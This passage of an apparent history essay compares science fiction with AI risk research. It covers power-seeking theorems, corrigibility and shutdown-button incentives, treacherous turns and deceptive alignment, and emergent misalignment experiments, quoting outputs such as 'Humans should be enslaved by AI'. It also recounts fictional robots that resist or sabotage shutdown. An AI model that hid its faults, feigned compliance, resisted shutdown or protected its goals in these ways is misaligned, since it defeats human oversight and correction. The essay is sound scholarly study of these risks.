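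The theorem does not depend on random draws. Take any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. Being off is best in the six where the off state gets the 9, and carrying on is best in the other 18. Swapping the rewards of "off" and A turns any assignment that makes being off best into one that makes carrying on best. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, with only the names of the states changed, at least as many assignments of rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

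"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the best result an agent can achieve, averaged over a range of possible goals. Suppose the reward for each state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off and can't leave that state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can still choose among three states gets 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore best for most goals, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

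The theorem is about ideal agents in simplified environments, but trained systems rarely find the best possible behaviour. It also counts every assignment of rewards equally, although designers don't choose a machine's goal at random. A designer who wants a machine to accept being switched off can pick one of the six assignments that favour it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good goals, and say they don't yet understand when seeking power would take power away from others.

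The action that gives more power is not always the best choice for most goals. Turner later gave a counterexample in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is the best choice for only a third of goals.

The theorem defines "most goals" exactly, and its proof, which takes nothing from fiction, shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any human instincts. It doesn't establish whether the goals that real training produces resemble a random sample of all possible goals.

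### What P-1 did first

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is the best evidence that these ideas had a precedent in fiction. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser credits it with self-preservation, resource-seeking and feigned defeat, thirty years before Omohundro's paper. In the novel, a student writes a program that breaks into computers and copies itself from one to the next, an idea Muehlhauser traces to John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). The program works out how to make itself more intelligent and learns to fake its own death so that it can grow in secret before turning on people.

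Remarkably for 1977, Ryan's program has reasons for what it does, and they are much the same reasons Omohundro gave. But the student wrote the program to take over computers, so taking over more of them is close to its original job. The plot doesn't show that a program written to play chess or forecast the weather would do the same.

A story about one machine can anticipate the claim that a machine might seek resources, and even the steps by which it would do so. It does not anticipate the claim that nearly all goals would lead a machine to seek resources, unless someone in the story gives a reason that would work for other goals too. Similarly, a novel in which two of the 23 guests at a party share a birthday describes something that can happen, and may make readers notice it, but a description of one party does not show that a match among 23 people is slightly more likely than not.

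Fiction sometimes comes close to making a general argument about AI risk. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL refuses to let Bowman back into the ship because the mission is too important to put at risk. The same reason could apply to almost any machine with a mission, but the film doesn't draw that conclusion.

Ryan has a stronger claim to have been first with feigned defeat, because the early technical version also only described what might happen. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that unsafe machines might imitate benevolence until they were powerful, since they could not pursue their goals if people destroyed them. Bostrom later called this the "treacherous turn". Ryan's P-1 pretends to be dead rather than harmless, but the strategy is the same. Muehlhauser's timeline shows that at least one person in the field knew of the novel by 2012. No record shows that Omohundro or Bostrom had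 read it before they wrote.

The general claim of instrumental convergence most probably arose separately, from economics. Fiction described feigned defeat before researchers did, but there is no proof that they got the idea from fiction.

### Indifference in place of malice

Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a machine might endanger people by using the energy and materials they need to live for something else. A superintelligent system that harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy could end human life without any hostility towards people. Stories about machine revolts usually give the machines a grievance, but the group thought this danger was more plausible than robots that resent their low status, an idea it dismissed as "the stuff of science fiction".

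Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis is his reply to the common objection that a machine clever enough to do harm would also be wise enough not to. He named the thesis in 2012, but his 2003 paper had already used the example of a superintelligent machine that makes paperclips.

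Bostrom supports the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. On this view, a machine could know everything about human suffering and not care. Bostrom also argues that even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a stronger desire might override them, or a machine might plan brilliantly without ever acquiring them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning for other days.

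The thesis is weaker than people sometimes take it to be. It only rules out relying on intelligence alone to make a machine kind. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. He also says only that most combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, which leaves open how likely each one is. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect machines trained on human writing to have fairly human goals.

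Bostrom quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky makes fun of old science fiction magazine covers that show a giant alien insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently never asked why an insect would find her attractive. Bostrom uses fiction here as an example of the mistake the thesis is meant to correct.

Other fiction had avoided that mistake long before. H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) describes the Martians as "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic", and they invade because their planet is growing cold. In Douglas Adams's radio comedy *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1978), aliens demolish the Earth to make way for a road. Wells and Adams were writing about aliens, but Lem's Golem XIV is a superhuman computer that shares almost nothing with people except curiosity.

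Dangerous indifference has a precedent in fiction, but the general thesis has an older source in philosophy, the view Hume published in 1739. Bostrom's argument does not depend on any story. Fiction writers and philosophers most likely reached the idea separately.

### A button that works

In 1970, Good argued that a clever machine might arrange things so that nobody could switch it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what goal designers could give a machine so that it would have no reason to prevent its own shutdown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had announced the work in *New paper* in October 2014.

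"Corrigibility" calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The paper concentrates on the simplest correction, a shutdown button, and seeks a goal that would meet five requirements. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button, and it should not try to get the button pressed. Any machines it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise it should do its normal job.

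The obvious design scores the machine on its normal work if nobody presses the button, and gives it a fixed reward for shutting down if someone does. Soares and colleagues proved that this fails if the reward is too low or too high. The invented figures below show why. The machine earns 10 points for its work, and if it behaves normally there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. It can spend one point's worth of work on hiding its faults, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, or on alarming its operators, which raises it to 90 per cent. The table shows its expected score.

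| Reward for shutting down | Behave normally | Hide faults | Alarm the operators | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Hide faults |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Behave normally |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Alarm the operators |

In this example, normal behaviour is best only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. Designers would have to know fairly precisely how much the machine expects to gain from its work, and that amount may change with its circumstances.

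One remedy is to reward the machine for shutting down by as much as it would have gained by continuing, so that it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. But then it has no reason to repair a broken button or to put one on the machines it builds. Soares and colleagues also considered adding penalties for deceiving people, but objected that the machine would still have a reason to search for tricks the penalties didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They found no solution that met all five requirements.

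Fiction had already described machines that resist their owners, and Asimov had proposed a design to prevent this. His laws put obedience above self-preservation, so a robot should let people switch it off. But preventing harm to people came before both, which is why the machines in "The Evitable Conflict" stay in charge. Asimov had therefore seen that a safety rule could stop people from switching a machine off. A machine that causes trouble so that someone will switch it off is much less familiar from fiction.

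Fiction raised the question of how to build a machine that accepts correction, and stories illustrate it well. The formal problem, with its requirements and proofs, came from Omohundro's argument and the mathematics of rational choice.

### Learning the wrong goal

Wiener worried that people would give a machine the wrong goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues argued that a machine could end up with the wrong goal even if people rewarded exactly the right behaviour.

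Suppose engineers train a robot to fetch boxes of medicine, and every medicine box in the training warehouse is red. A robot that has learned to fetch medicine and one that has learned to fetch red things will get identical scores. Training adjusts the robot according to its scores, so it doesn't distinguish between the two goals. In a new warehouse with white medicine boxes, the second robot may efficiently fetch red fire extinguishers instead of medicine.

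Hubinger and his colleagues worried mainly about trained systems that search for plans themselves, since such a system could pursue the wrong goal very skilfully. They compared training to evolution, which selected people for having children but gave them other desires that lead them to use contraception. They also argued that a system that understood its own training might behave well to keep its goal, because bad behaviour would lead the trainers to change it.

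Parts of the argument are much older. The learning machine Turing described in 1951 would come to value whatever had regularly accompanied pleasure, which might not be what the schoolmaster meant to teach. In fiction, the closest precedent is Lem's *Golem XIV* (1973), whose computer never adopts the loyalties its makers try to instil. Lem attributed this to its high intelligence. He did not suggest that the training could have fitted two different goals equally well, which is the central point of the later argument.

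A story by Lem described the outcome 46 years before the 2019 technical paper but gave a different reason for it. The paper's argument came from machine learning, and nothing on record connects it with Lem.

### Insecure code and misbehaviour everywhere

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that neither the stories nor the theories had clearly predicted. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extra training (fine-tuning) on examples of insecure code, about 6,000 of them according to Boing Boing (2025). In each example, a user asks for programming help, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model about other topics.

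*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, saying that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. In Quanta Magazine's account, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts and was told that "Humans should be enslaved by AI." Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They published a later version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026, according to the references in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

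The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* puts the rate of misaligned answers at about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues also trained models on examples in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching purposes, and found no broad misbehaviour, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Owain Evans, who led the research, wrote that "we cannot fully explain it" and said that safety researchers surveyed before publication had found the results highly surprising.

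Other teams produced the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice, on 168 questions outside those subjects. Each model answered every question eight times, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial data raised the rate in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists cases in which the effect followed from reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how people score it, and even from rewards with no harmful content.

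The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared the internals of OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced such features in other models to texts about villains and domination, so the models may be imitating stories. *Knowingly Wrong* attributes another proposal to Soligo and colleagues, that general bad behaviour is easier for a model to learn than bad behaviour confined to one subject.

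Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues showed that such repairs may only hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversation, and less than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25 per cent when they told it to answer in a template that looked like code. They trained another model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

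Critics doubt that the effect is as solid as the early reports implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. Models seemed to recover almost at once when given good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.88 per cent of coherent answers counted as misaligned after models were fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 per cent after harmless data about scatological preferences. An earlier study had found only 4.01 per cent after training on insecure code, so low rates may be a side effect of almost any fine-tuning, though that can't easily explain rates of 25 or 40 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied from question to question, and that they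 could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. No single percentage describes the effect, but too many teams have produced it for it to be a quirk of one experiment.

Hubinger's argument came closest to predicting emergent misalignment, because examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious". But it gave no reason to expect a model to learn the broader lesson. A literal-minded machine like the one Wiener described would have learned only to write insecure code. The closest case in fiction is probably HAL, who has to keep one secret and ends up killing the crew, but Clarke attributed the killings to something like guilt. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by experiment, rather than taking the idea from fiction or theory.

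## Science fiction readers in the early AI laboratories

The first AI laboratories were full of science fiction readers. If reading science fiction makes people afraid of artificial intelligence, those laboratories should have produced many warnings. This is a rough test of the distortion charge, but it covers a whole community of readers, while each earlier case followed one author.

### From *Astounding* to the ARPANET

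John W. Campbell edited *Astounding Science Fiction* for readers with some technical training and printed articles on science alongside stories such as Asimov's "Runaround" and Williamson's "With Folded Hands". In 1949, a year after Wiener's book came out, he ran an article on cybernetics. In May 1950 he ran a long article by L. Ron Hubbard, one of his regular authors. It compared the mind to a computing machine and introduced dianetics, the forerunner of Scientology.

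Marvin Minsky, who later co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was 14 when "Runaround" appeared. Fifty years later, he recalled that he had never stopped thinking about how minds might work since then. The story is about a robot that malfunctions, but it made him want to study minds rather than fear robots.

The best documented debt to fiction in these laboratories is *Spacewar!*, a computer game in which two players steer spaceships and fire torpedoes at each other. Graetz (1962) writes in *Spacewar! Real-Time Capability of the PDP-1* that he and his friends Wayne Wiitanen and Stephen Russell thought of it in December 1961, while discussing what to do with the large screen of a new computer at MIT. Russell had already programmed the first version of Lisp, the language that John McCarthy designed for AI research. He and others finished the game in 1962.

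Graetz (1983) wrote in *The Origin of Spacewar!* that the game was "Kimball Kinnison's fault", referring to the hero of E. E. Smith's Lensman novels. Russell, another of the game's creators, had just finished reading them. He said, in a remark reproduced by Gaming Archive, that Smith's heroes were always being chased across the galaxy and had to "invent their way out of their problem". Two of the game's creators therefore named the books, and the likeness is specific. *Spacewar!* came from fiction, but it has no thinking machine in it. The game stayed popular well into the 1970s, according to *Space Odyssey*, a history of its spread between computer laboratories, and the Stanford AI laboratory held an "Intergalactic Spacewar Olympics" in 1972.

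Science fiction fans also made heavy use of a computer at MIT's AI laboratory. In September 1979 Richard Brodie, in his first week at Xerox, connected to it from his desk and started SF-LOVERS, a mailing list on the ARPANET, the American military's research network. Chiappa (2012), who pieced this together for an internet history group, notes that the machine had 400 megabytes of storage for about a hundred users. The earliest surviving message announced that a novel by James Schmitz was out in paperback. Four months later the list was "bringing MIT-AI to its knees" (Trei 1985, *The birth of SF-Lovers*), and the moderator began to combine the messages into digests.

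The topics in *SF-LOVERS Digest V3 #132* (1981) include Ursula Le Guin's Earthsea books, the film *Outland*, *The Jetsons*, the moons of Jupiter and "Cyber SF". Enough fans used the network to overload one of the field's main computers, but many of the list's subscribers worked outside the AI laboratories, so the list does not show how many AI researchers were fans.

### What leading researchers said about danger

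The table lists remarks by prominent researchers at MIT and Stanford. A longer search would surely add others.

| Year | Researcher | Occasion | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky | Quoted in *Life* magazine | People may be unable to control such powerful minds |
| 1976 | John McCarthy | Comments on a draft by Minsky | There may be dangers, but not those of science fiction |
| 1976 | Michael Dertouzos | Interview in *People* magazine | Patients in heart surgery already depend on a machine's control |
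| 1976 | Joseph Weizenbaum | *Computer Power and Human Reason* | AI researchers fail to question their effect on humanity |
| 1979 | Hans Moravec | Article in *Analog* | Machines will outclass people, which is mostly good |
| 1984 | Marvin Minsky | Afterword to a novella | A slight mistake could make a machine put its goals first |

Only Minsky's two remarks are warnings that people might lose control of machines, and the first is doubtful. The journalist Brad Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that "man's limited mind" might not be able to control such machines. Darrach wrote that he felt taken in by "a clever piece of science fiction" until other researchers told him that only Minsky's timetable was wishful. Minsky reportedly disputed the article's quotations later.

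Journalists themselves often brought the frightening stories into discussions of AI. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of the science fiction magazines. Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, made his remark about surgery after an interviewer asked whether a computer could become as human as HAL. Afflictor's *Will The Computer Eventually Be As Common As The Typewriter?* reprints the exchange.

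Weizenbaum objected to giving computers decisions that he thought only people should make. He was not predicting a takeover either. According to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a study of how AI researchers of the 1970s saw their social responsibilities, historians have tended to present him as a lone heretic, although concern about the effects of new technology was already familiar in the field by 1972.

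In 1976 McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and founded the Stanford laboratory, responded to a draft in which Minsky had discussed science fiction scenarios. He said Minsky underestimated how much the needs of a plot had distorted writers' ideas about AI. A writer needs a conflict between two sides of roughly equal strength that one person's effort can decide. The characters must also fail to think of something until the climax, even if most people in their position would have thought of it years earlier.

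McCarthy thought nobody should let a poorly understood program act on its own where its actions could be disastrous. He objected less to programs that only gave advice, as long as people used them as a source of ideas and did not simply trust them. He also thought engineers could make machines obedient and require them to tell the user all the consequences of any plan. Lem's regulating machine had shown the weakness of that last requirement, since it could not disclose consequences it had not predicted.

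Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, expected machines to take over and was cheerful about it. He published *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* in *Analog*, the science fiction magazine that Campbell had renamed from *Astounding*. In the acknowledgements to an earlier essay, *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977), he listed HAL 9000 among the "entities" that had inspired or helped him.

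Moravec estimated that a human brain had about a million times the computing power of the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories. A small computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall by a factor of 100 in five years and by another factor of 10 in the next five, which would bring the cost down to $1 million, roughly the price of a large computer. Like Good, he thought such machines would then work as engineers and improve themselves.

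Moravec, an admirer of HAL writing in a science fiction magazine, concluded that "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed", however benevolent the machines were, and that the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. He accepted the idea of machine takeover without fear, and regarded the machines as humanity's descendants. He called attempts to hold them back "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide", arguing that a virus, an asteroid or the death of the sun would eventually destroy a species that had not produced something hardier.

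### Minsky's afterword of 1984

Minsky gave his fullest warning in an afterword to Vinge's *True Names*, the novella about hackers and a slow-thinking program. He predicted that programmers would soon express their intentions instead of spelling out every step, and an intelligent program would write the code. He saw three risks in this.

The first is self-deception. People like to think that they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. Minsky thought of the mind as a society of many parts, so he denied that it contained a single pure wish. Someone who wants both to lose weight and to eat cake every evening does not have one goal that a better programming language could capture. This view goes further than Wiener's advice to check that a machine's purpose is the one we really want, because that advice only works if such a purpose exists.

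The second risk comes from letting a servant choose the means. The more methods a servant can use, the more ways a request can go wrong, and the owner may not notice until it is too late. Minsky's examples are *Faust*, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw". Wiener had used the last two together from 1960, while he and Minsky were both at MIT, so Minsky may well have taken them from him.

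He called the third the "ultimate risk". People would be tempted to build programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful, partly to avoid having to work out what they wanted. A person with three wishes might likewise begin by asking the genie what to wish for. With machines that powerful, he wrote, it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

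Minsky hardly defends this last claim, but the first two risks give it some support. A program that keeps improving will keep finding new methods, which increases the second risk. And people who have asked the program what they should want have little left to check its answer against. But it does not follow that the *slightest* accident would be enough, since many small errors in a goal would do only small harm.

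Minsky illustrates the ultimate risk with four fictional machines: the robots of "With Folded Hands", Colossus, HAL and Vinge's Mailman. He describes the Mailman as having "motives of its very own", but in the story one of the hackers discovers that government programmers designed it to protect computer systems, and that it was protecting them from everyone, including their owners. The Mailman is therefore a better example of careless design than Minsky realised.

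Minsky's argument is no weaker without the four machines. It combines Wiener's worry about goals with Good's self-improving machines and Minsky's own theory of the mind, so fiction illustrated the warning but did not originate it. Fiction did give him the occasion to write it, but it also limited his audience, since a researcher who read only technical journals would not have come across it. He saw the afterword as more than a favour to a novelist. His own version of the text (1984), which he labelled for *The Society of Mind*, his book on how minds work, keeps all three risks. In 1985 he gave an after-dinner speech to a computer industry forum that shared much of the afterword's content, according to *MarvinMinskySpeaks*, a page on a personal website, though its author does not mention whether the speech included the warning.

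### Fiction by AI researchers

Minsky's next warning was in a novel he wrote with the science fiction writer Harry Harrison, an old friend. Harrison liked *The Society of Mind* and suggested that a novel could bring its ideas to more people. They agreed that Harrison would draft the plot and Minsky would supply the technical material, and they published *The Turing Option* in 1992. Minsky (1992) later released two chapters that Harrison and the publisher's editor had cut for slowing the story down.

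In these chapters, a programmer, Brian, has built a robot, Robin, which offers to play chess with his colleague Ben. Robin keeps getting stuck. A supervising program inside it detects that the chess has stopped and gives Robin a new top-level goal of preventing anything from interfering with the game. When Brian reaches for the shutdown switch, Robin pushes him away and cuts his arm. Ben works out that Robin did this because being switched off would have kept it from playing chess.

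Steve Omohundro used almost the same example fifteen years later to explain why a machine with a harmless goal might resist shutdown. There is no sign that he had seen the cut chapters. Minsky's version is a slightly weaker argument because Robin has an explicit goal to remove obstacles, whereas Omohundro's robot needs only the goal of playing chess. Still, Robin adopts that explicit goal because of the chess, without being told to.

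Brian then adds a censor that blocks any action likely to injure someone. Robin welds a metal plate over the switch, which injures nobody. It then connects the switch to a high-voltage line, which the censor allows because nobody can touch the switch through the plate. Brian prises off the plate and is nearly electrocuted. He makes the censor cleverer, and Robin blunts every tool in the laboratory and welds all the hard objects together so that nobody can use them as clubs. A rule against causing mental pain leads Robin to erase its own memory in case something in it upsets someone. Later, a rebuilt Robin stops learning because new knowledge might change its goals, which it says "might amount to suicide".

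So Minsky had described resistance to shutdown, the failure of patched safety rules and the protection of existing goals before AI safety researchers treated them formally. He was writing a story, but he was thinking as an AI researcher about how programs go wrong. He expected to share the drafts with Asimov, who was by then too ill. The editing also supports McCarthy's complaint about plots. Harrison and the editor removed the most technical account of the danger because it made the novel worse, and Minsky came to agree.

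McCarthy published a story too, "The Robot and the Baby", in 2001. In its imagined future, the law forbids robots to look or behave like people so that children will not become attached to them. A neglectful mother tells her household robot to love her baby for her. The robot reasons, in lines of formal logic, that it should pretend to love the baby because the baby will otherwise die. The robot is obedient, and the danger to the baby comes from a person. McCarthy had argued in 1976 that giving programs human motives would be difficult and unwise, and the story applies that view.

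### Why the laboratories were so quiet

Few warnings came out of these laboratories, which is evidence against the claim that science fiction frightens everyone who reads it. But frightened readers may have stayed out of AI, which would hide a large effect. Suppose that stories about robots frighten 300 of 1,000 young readers and excite the other 700. If 1 per cent of the frightened readers and 10 per cent of the excited ones go into AI, the laboratories gain 3 worried researchers and 70 enthusiasts. Only about 4 per cent of the readers in the laboratories are worried, although the stories frightened 30 per cent of all readers. These numbers are invented, but the bias is probably real, since few people spend their careers building something they dread.

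The effect also depends on which stories people read. Most of Asimov's robot stories are puzzles in which clever engineers find the fault. The Smith novels that inspired *Spacewar!* are mainly about battles in space. Someone could read both for years without learning to fear computers, though anyone who subscribed to *Astounding* in 1947 would also have read about Williamson's robots.

Researchers also had reasons to sound confident. Moravec wrote in 1977 that his colleagues avoided saying that their computers were far too slow, partly because AI might look impractical and lose funding. Keeping quiet about danger is somewhat different, because a researcher who warns that machines may become uncontrollable is also claiming that the research will work. The fear of losing funding may have discouraged such warnings too, but Moravec's remark does not establish that.

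The limits of the machines were a more ordinary reason for calm. In 1977 the best chess programs played like good amateurs, and programs that answered spoken commands recognized about a hundred words. People who worked with these machines had little reason to worry about controlling them soon, whether or not they read science fiction. To separate the influence of fiction from other influences, a historian would have to compare researchers who read it with colleagues in the same laboratories who did not, but the surviving memoirs and mailing lists mostly record the fans.

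## What the founders of AI safety read and cited

On 7 September 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 18, told a mailing list that Vernor Vinge's *True Names* had decided his career. In the message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he describes borrowing the book from a library and reading, in the second paragraph of page 47, that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" and that the world would then "pass beyond our understanding". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Yudkowsky later co-founded the Singularity Institute and did as much as anyone to turn AI risk into a field of research.

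The sentence on page 47 comes from the commentary in a collection of Vinge's fiction, where he speaks for himself, so this isn't a case of a founder of AI safety taking his main idea from a story. Vinge had made the same forecast in *Omni* in 1983. Yudkowsky read this nonfiction claim in a volume of science fiction as a teenager, when he was unlikely to come across a paper for a NASA symposium. A mocking profile in the New Statesman (2025) reports that Yudkowsky found out about the singularity from "the science fiction writer Vinge", which is accurate but could easily lead a reader to suppose that he found it in a story.

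### From enthusiasm to worry

Vinge's sentence did not frighten Yudkowsky. He had grown up with Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a journalist's book about scientists with extravagant plans for the future, and he wanted to upload his mind and walk through his favourite fictional worlds. A few months after reading Vinge, he published an essay urging people to bring the singularity about. He was sure "the Powers will be ethical" and would upgrade him to their level. "Powers" is Vinge's name for the superhuman minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, so Yudkowsky probably took some of his vocabulary from Vinge's fiction too.

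By September 1998 he still expected the machines to be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms", since "simple efficiency may require it". This is close to the indifference he would describe in 2010, but he was not yet warning anyone. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity would be almost the same whether the probability of such outcomes was 0 or 90 per cent, and asked why anyone should put off the choice between the singularity and extinction.

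Ten years later, in *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave a fuller account of his early reading. At nine he read another nonfiction book, *A Step Farther Out*, by the science fiction novelist Jerry Pournelle. Pournelle was answering writers who predicted famine and exhausted resources. Yudkowsky concluded that scientists and engineers had made life better while frightened people tried to stop them, and he became suspicious of anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits.

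According to *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky began to change his mind in 1997 or 1998 during an argument about molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build machines atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said that defending against such machines would be easy, and some imagined unbreakable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He then decided that people should build AI as fast as possible, so that it arrived before nanotechnology, and only later recognised this as a mistake.

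The two accounts agree on roughly when he began to think about extinction but differ on why he wanted to continue. In the 2008 essay, he gives the race against nanotechnology as his reason. In 1998 he also wrote that humanity would certainly die out within a billion years, and wondered whether it was so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater". He may have held both views at once, but someone who read only the later essay would miss how willing he had been to accept extinction. Most founders' accounts of their reading are later recollections of this kind.

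Yudkowsky declined to blame science fiction for his early optimism. Pournelle had often warned that one careless moment with a pressure suit could kill you, but in the novels this happened to minor characters, while the hero usually survived. The young Yudkowsky therefore did not take the warning seriously, so if stories distorted his judgement, they made him too calm about danger.

### The Extropians list

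The mailing list he wrote to started in 1991 and belonged to the Extropians, who hoped that technology would remove the limits on human life, including ageing and death. Muehlhauser writes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that its members proposed ideas in hundreds of discussions, and that Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others later developed these ideas in public.

Many members read science fiction. The philosopher Max More, who led the Extropian movement, mentions in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that the cryptographer Hal Finney reviewed Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* for *Extropy Online*. Yudkowsky's recollection of the nanotechnology debate includes the oath "for Ghu's sake", which refers to a mock god that science fiction fans invented in the 1930s. But members also argued about physics, economics and computer security, and people could take part without having read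 any of the novels.

This makes it harder to prove that anyone reached an idea independently of fiction. A member who had never read Vinge's books could pick up his ideas from a member who had. The members had also agreed to keep the early discussions private, so historians cannot read the messages from the first few years, when members would have been discussing Vinge's 1993 paper as something new. Muehlhauser thought the agreement covered everything before 1998, but he conceded that he had probably got the year wrong after a reader found messages from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive.

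### Founders who name an argument

Bostrom was part of these discussions but dislikes science fiction. In the *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), he says that what matters is whether people have a good enough reason to change their beliefs, not whether they can think of something extreme. Another profile, *the misfit prodigy*, describes the book he remembers as formative, a library volume of nineteenth-century German philosophy that he took to a forest clearing in 1989.

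One of Bostrom's earliest essays, *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), discusses the doomsday argument of the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, which concludes that human extinction is likely to come sooner than we would otherwise think and doesn't involve machines. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Before considering your own place in the order of births, you think the two totals are equally likely. If you are a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance of having your exact place is one in 200 billion if the total is the smaller one and one in 200 trillion if it is the larger. Your place is a thousand times as likely under the smaller total, so the odds of an early end rise from even to 1,000 to 1.

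The argument shows that Bostrom could come to think about extinction through probability theory, without a story about robots. It leaves the cause of extinction unspecified, and many philosophers deny that people should treat themselves as random draws.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also cites nonfiction as an influence. He told TIME that more than twenty years earlier, while working as a software engineer, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He has not changed the estimate since. Kurzweil's book is a forecast, though it includes conversations with an invented woman called Molly. Legg credits it for his estimate of when AI will arrive, which is separate from his view of the danger. In a 2011 interview he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century.

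Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace a line from Vinge's essays of 1983 and 1993 through Kurzweil to Bostrom. By this account, even the readers of nonfiction were indirectly influenced by a novelist. But they also describe an earlier predecessor, the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to propose a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams was extrapolating a statistical trend, as Vinge and Kurzweil later did with computer hardware, so the reasoning did not have to come from a novelist.

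The computer scientist Stuart Russell came to the subject through his own field. He and Peter Norvig ended their 1995 textbook by asking what would happen if AI research succeeded. When Russell later argued that machines should be uncertain about what people want, he quoted Wiener's 1960 warning about "the purpose put into the machine". His source was technical, though Wiener had used Goethe and Jacobs to explain the warning.

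### Founders who name fiction

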